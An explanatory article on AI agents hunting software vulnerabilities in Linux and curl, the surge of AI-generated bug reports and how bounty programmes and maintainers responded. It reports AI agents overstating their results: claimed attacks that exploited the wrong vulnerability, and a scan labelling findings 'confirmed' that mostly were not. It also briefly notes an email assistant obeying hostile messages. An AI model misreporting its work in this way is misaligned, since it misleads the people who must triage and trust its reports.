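1. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant code that users with few privileges can reach, which came to about 7% of the total.
2. A second group examined that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Further agents tried to trigger each bug on an isolated virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. Other agents tried to turn the most promising bugs into attacks on a machine with the standard protections switched on.
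5. Agents wrote patches, and human researchers reviewed each attack, patch and severity rating before anything went to the maintainers.

The computing cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 exploitable weaknesses. That excludes the salaries of the researchers, who had to check everything, so the full cost may be much higher. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but reviewers found that 20 had exploited a different vulnerability from the one the agent was supposed to test. OpenAI then added an independent check. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already required a security engineer to review anything an automated system found before the company reported it to others.

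Models are less reliable when they only read code and give an opinion. Stenberg accepted an offer to have Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, examine curl. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes his account of the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The word amused him because the AI had done the confirming. In *The pressure* (2026), he says that first scan found one real security problem, of low severity. Stenberg (2026) also reviewed 45 findings from an AI scan of curl. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The last was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

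A scan that reports 36 ordinary bugs and five vulnerabilities is still useful to developers who want better software, but much less so to a triage team that has to find the five vulnerabilities quickly.

Companies also use models to defend themselves. At OpenAI, AI systems sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and models search the company's network for excessive permissions and unintended connections. Sophos argues that using models gives companies an advantage over attackers, because a company can give its model the source code, while outsiders usually have only the finished product. Companies don't have this advantage with open-source software such as Linux and curl, because anyone can read the code.

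Faster discovery has greatly increased the number of fixes. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026 and 966 in September's, according to TechRadar. These counts don't measure how much safer customers are, because customers still have to install the updates and attackers can use similar models to look for the flaws that remain. OpenAI advises people to assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date operating system can take full control of that system.

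### What happened to the people who read the reports

At first, many of the extra reports that maintainers received were worthless. Before 2025, more than 15% of the reports to curl's bounty described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, which Stenberg blames partly on AI and partly on people who exaggerated whatever they found. LWN reports that he first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public ridicule helped, but not enough, so the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January.

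The quality of reports then recovered, but the workload did not ease. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) records in April that 15% to 16% of reports were again identifying real vulnerabilities, that nearly all of them involved AI, and that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg already worked more than 50 hours a week, and his wife had begun to worry about his health. Good reports created more work than bad ones because each real vulnerability needs a patch, an investigation of its history and a public warning.

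It is unclear whether ending the rewards drove out the bad reports, because the AI tools were improving over the same months and curl also changed the platform on which it received reports, then changed back. Other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, hadn't seen a similar surge in 2025, so rewards alone can't explain curl's. Curl kept receiving valuable reports after it stopped paying for them. In October it released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities at once, including only its third of high severity since 2021. A report of that flaw had persuaded the maintainers to bring the release forward.

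Other programmes changed their terms in 2026, and most of them blamed automated reports.

| Programme | Change | Reason or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Google, open-source software | Stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October | A rise in automated reports, most of them invalid |
| Google, Chrome | Cut rewards, some to a tenth of their former value | Wants proof that a bug exists, and ended some bonuses after a surge of AI-driven reports |
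| Google, Pixel phones | Offers up to $1.5 million for the most serious attack | Wants bugs that matter most to users and that AI tools find hard |
| Internet Bug Bounty, which paid curl's rewards | Paused new reports | Too many AI-generated reports |
| Intel | Suspended a bounty of up to $100,000 per flaw | No confirmed reason |

ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google's announcement, which promises an update in early 2027 but gives no date for reopening. The details of the other changes come from SecurityWeek (2026), Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*. Google still expects to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, and OpenAI has raised its rewards. Both companies are paying more for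 difficult findings, while Google is refusing or discounting those that a model can produce easily.

Asking for proof is a sensible response, but bounty rules usually require hackers to stop once they have some evidence. Sophos now thinks that programmes may need to let trusted researchers go further in controlled conditions. One invented report was so vivid that Sophos's engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce it. Sophos suggests that a company could automatically run the reporter's demonstration on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report. This would work well for a firewall, but the system would have to run the demonstration many times for an email assistant that obeys a hostile message only sometimes.

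Funding the maintainers would also help. In March, a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to two open-source security initiatives. OpenAI's search of Linux alone cost about a tenth of that and left volunteers and other companies' engineers with hundreds of weaknesses to repair.

### What can human hackers still do better?

Google's new terms are based on the assumption that some kinds of bug are still hard for AI tools to find. Sophos likewise recommends paying for new types of weakness and for attacks that combine several steps. In its article, Michael Skelton of the bounty platform Bugcrowd says skilled hackers now find one way around a permission check and then use AI to look for the same mistake across a customer's whole system. Such weaknesses used to take years to surface, but can now do so within hours or days.

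That division may not last. OpenAI's researchers examined 166 of the Linux attacks and counted ten techniques that neither they nor the outside experts they consulted had seen before. This is strong evidence against the view that only people invent attacks. But OpenAI hasn't published the techniques, so few others can judge how original they are. A kernel is also an unusually suitable target for an AI agent, because the agent can try thousands of ideas on a virtual machine, and gaining full control is a clear sign of success.

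Many weaknesses in AI products don't produce such a clear signal. An agent can't easily tell whether a chatbot's legal advice would mislead a frightened tenant, or whether employees will approve a suspicious message without reading it. People also notice when the rules of a test are wrong, as OpenAI's reviewers did with the 20 misattributed attacks. For the next few years, skilled testers will probably be more useful for choosing what to test and judging the results than for the number of bugs they find.

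### Who pays for the searches that fail?

Hackers earn a bounty only when they succeed, so their unsuccessful work is unpaid. Sophos has paid $599,695 since 2017, about $447 for each rewarded vulnerability but $85 for each submission, because about 81% of submissions earned nothing. In 2025, about 420 people took part and shared $59,400, an average of about $141 each. One of them earned $6,000 for three reports, so most of the others probably earned less than the average or nothing.

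These averages include careless reports that took minutes to write. A skilled hacker does better, but the expected payment still covers only a few hours of work. To earn $50 an hour with a 19% chance of being paid $447, she can spend about 1.7 hours on a report (0.19 × 447 ÷ 50). With a 60% chance, she can spend a little over five. Neither figure accounts for the days when she finds nothing to report. Using OpenAI's average payment before its latest increase, about $591, wouldn't change the result much.

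A company that runs its own search accepts this cost as normal. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching Linux for bugs, and that covered the 584 possible bugs its agents couldn't reproduce as well as those they could. A bounty hunter who rents a model to do the same has to pay for the failed searches herself, and she also loses money when the model finds a bug but somebody else reports it first.
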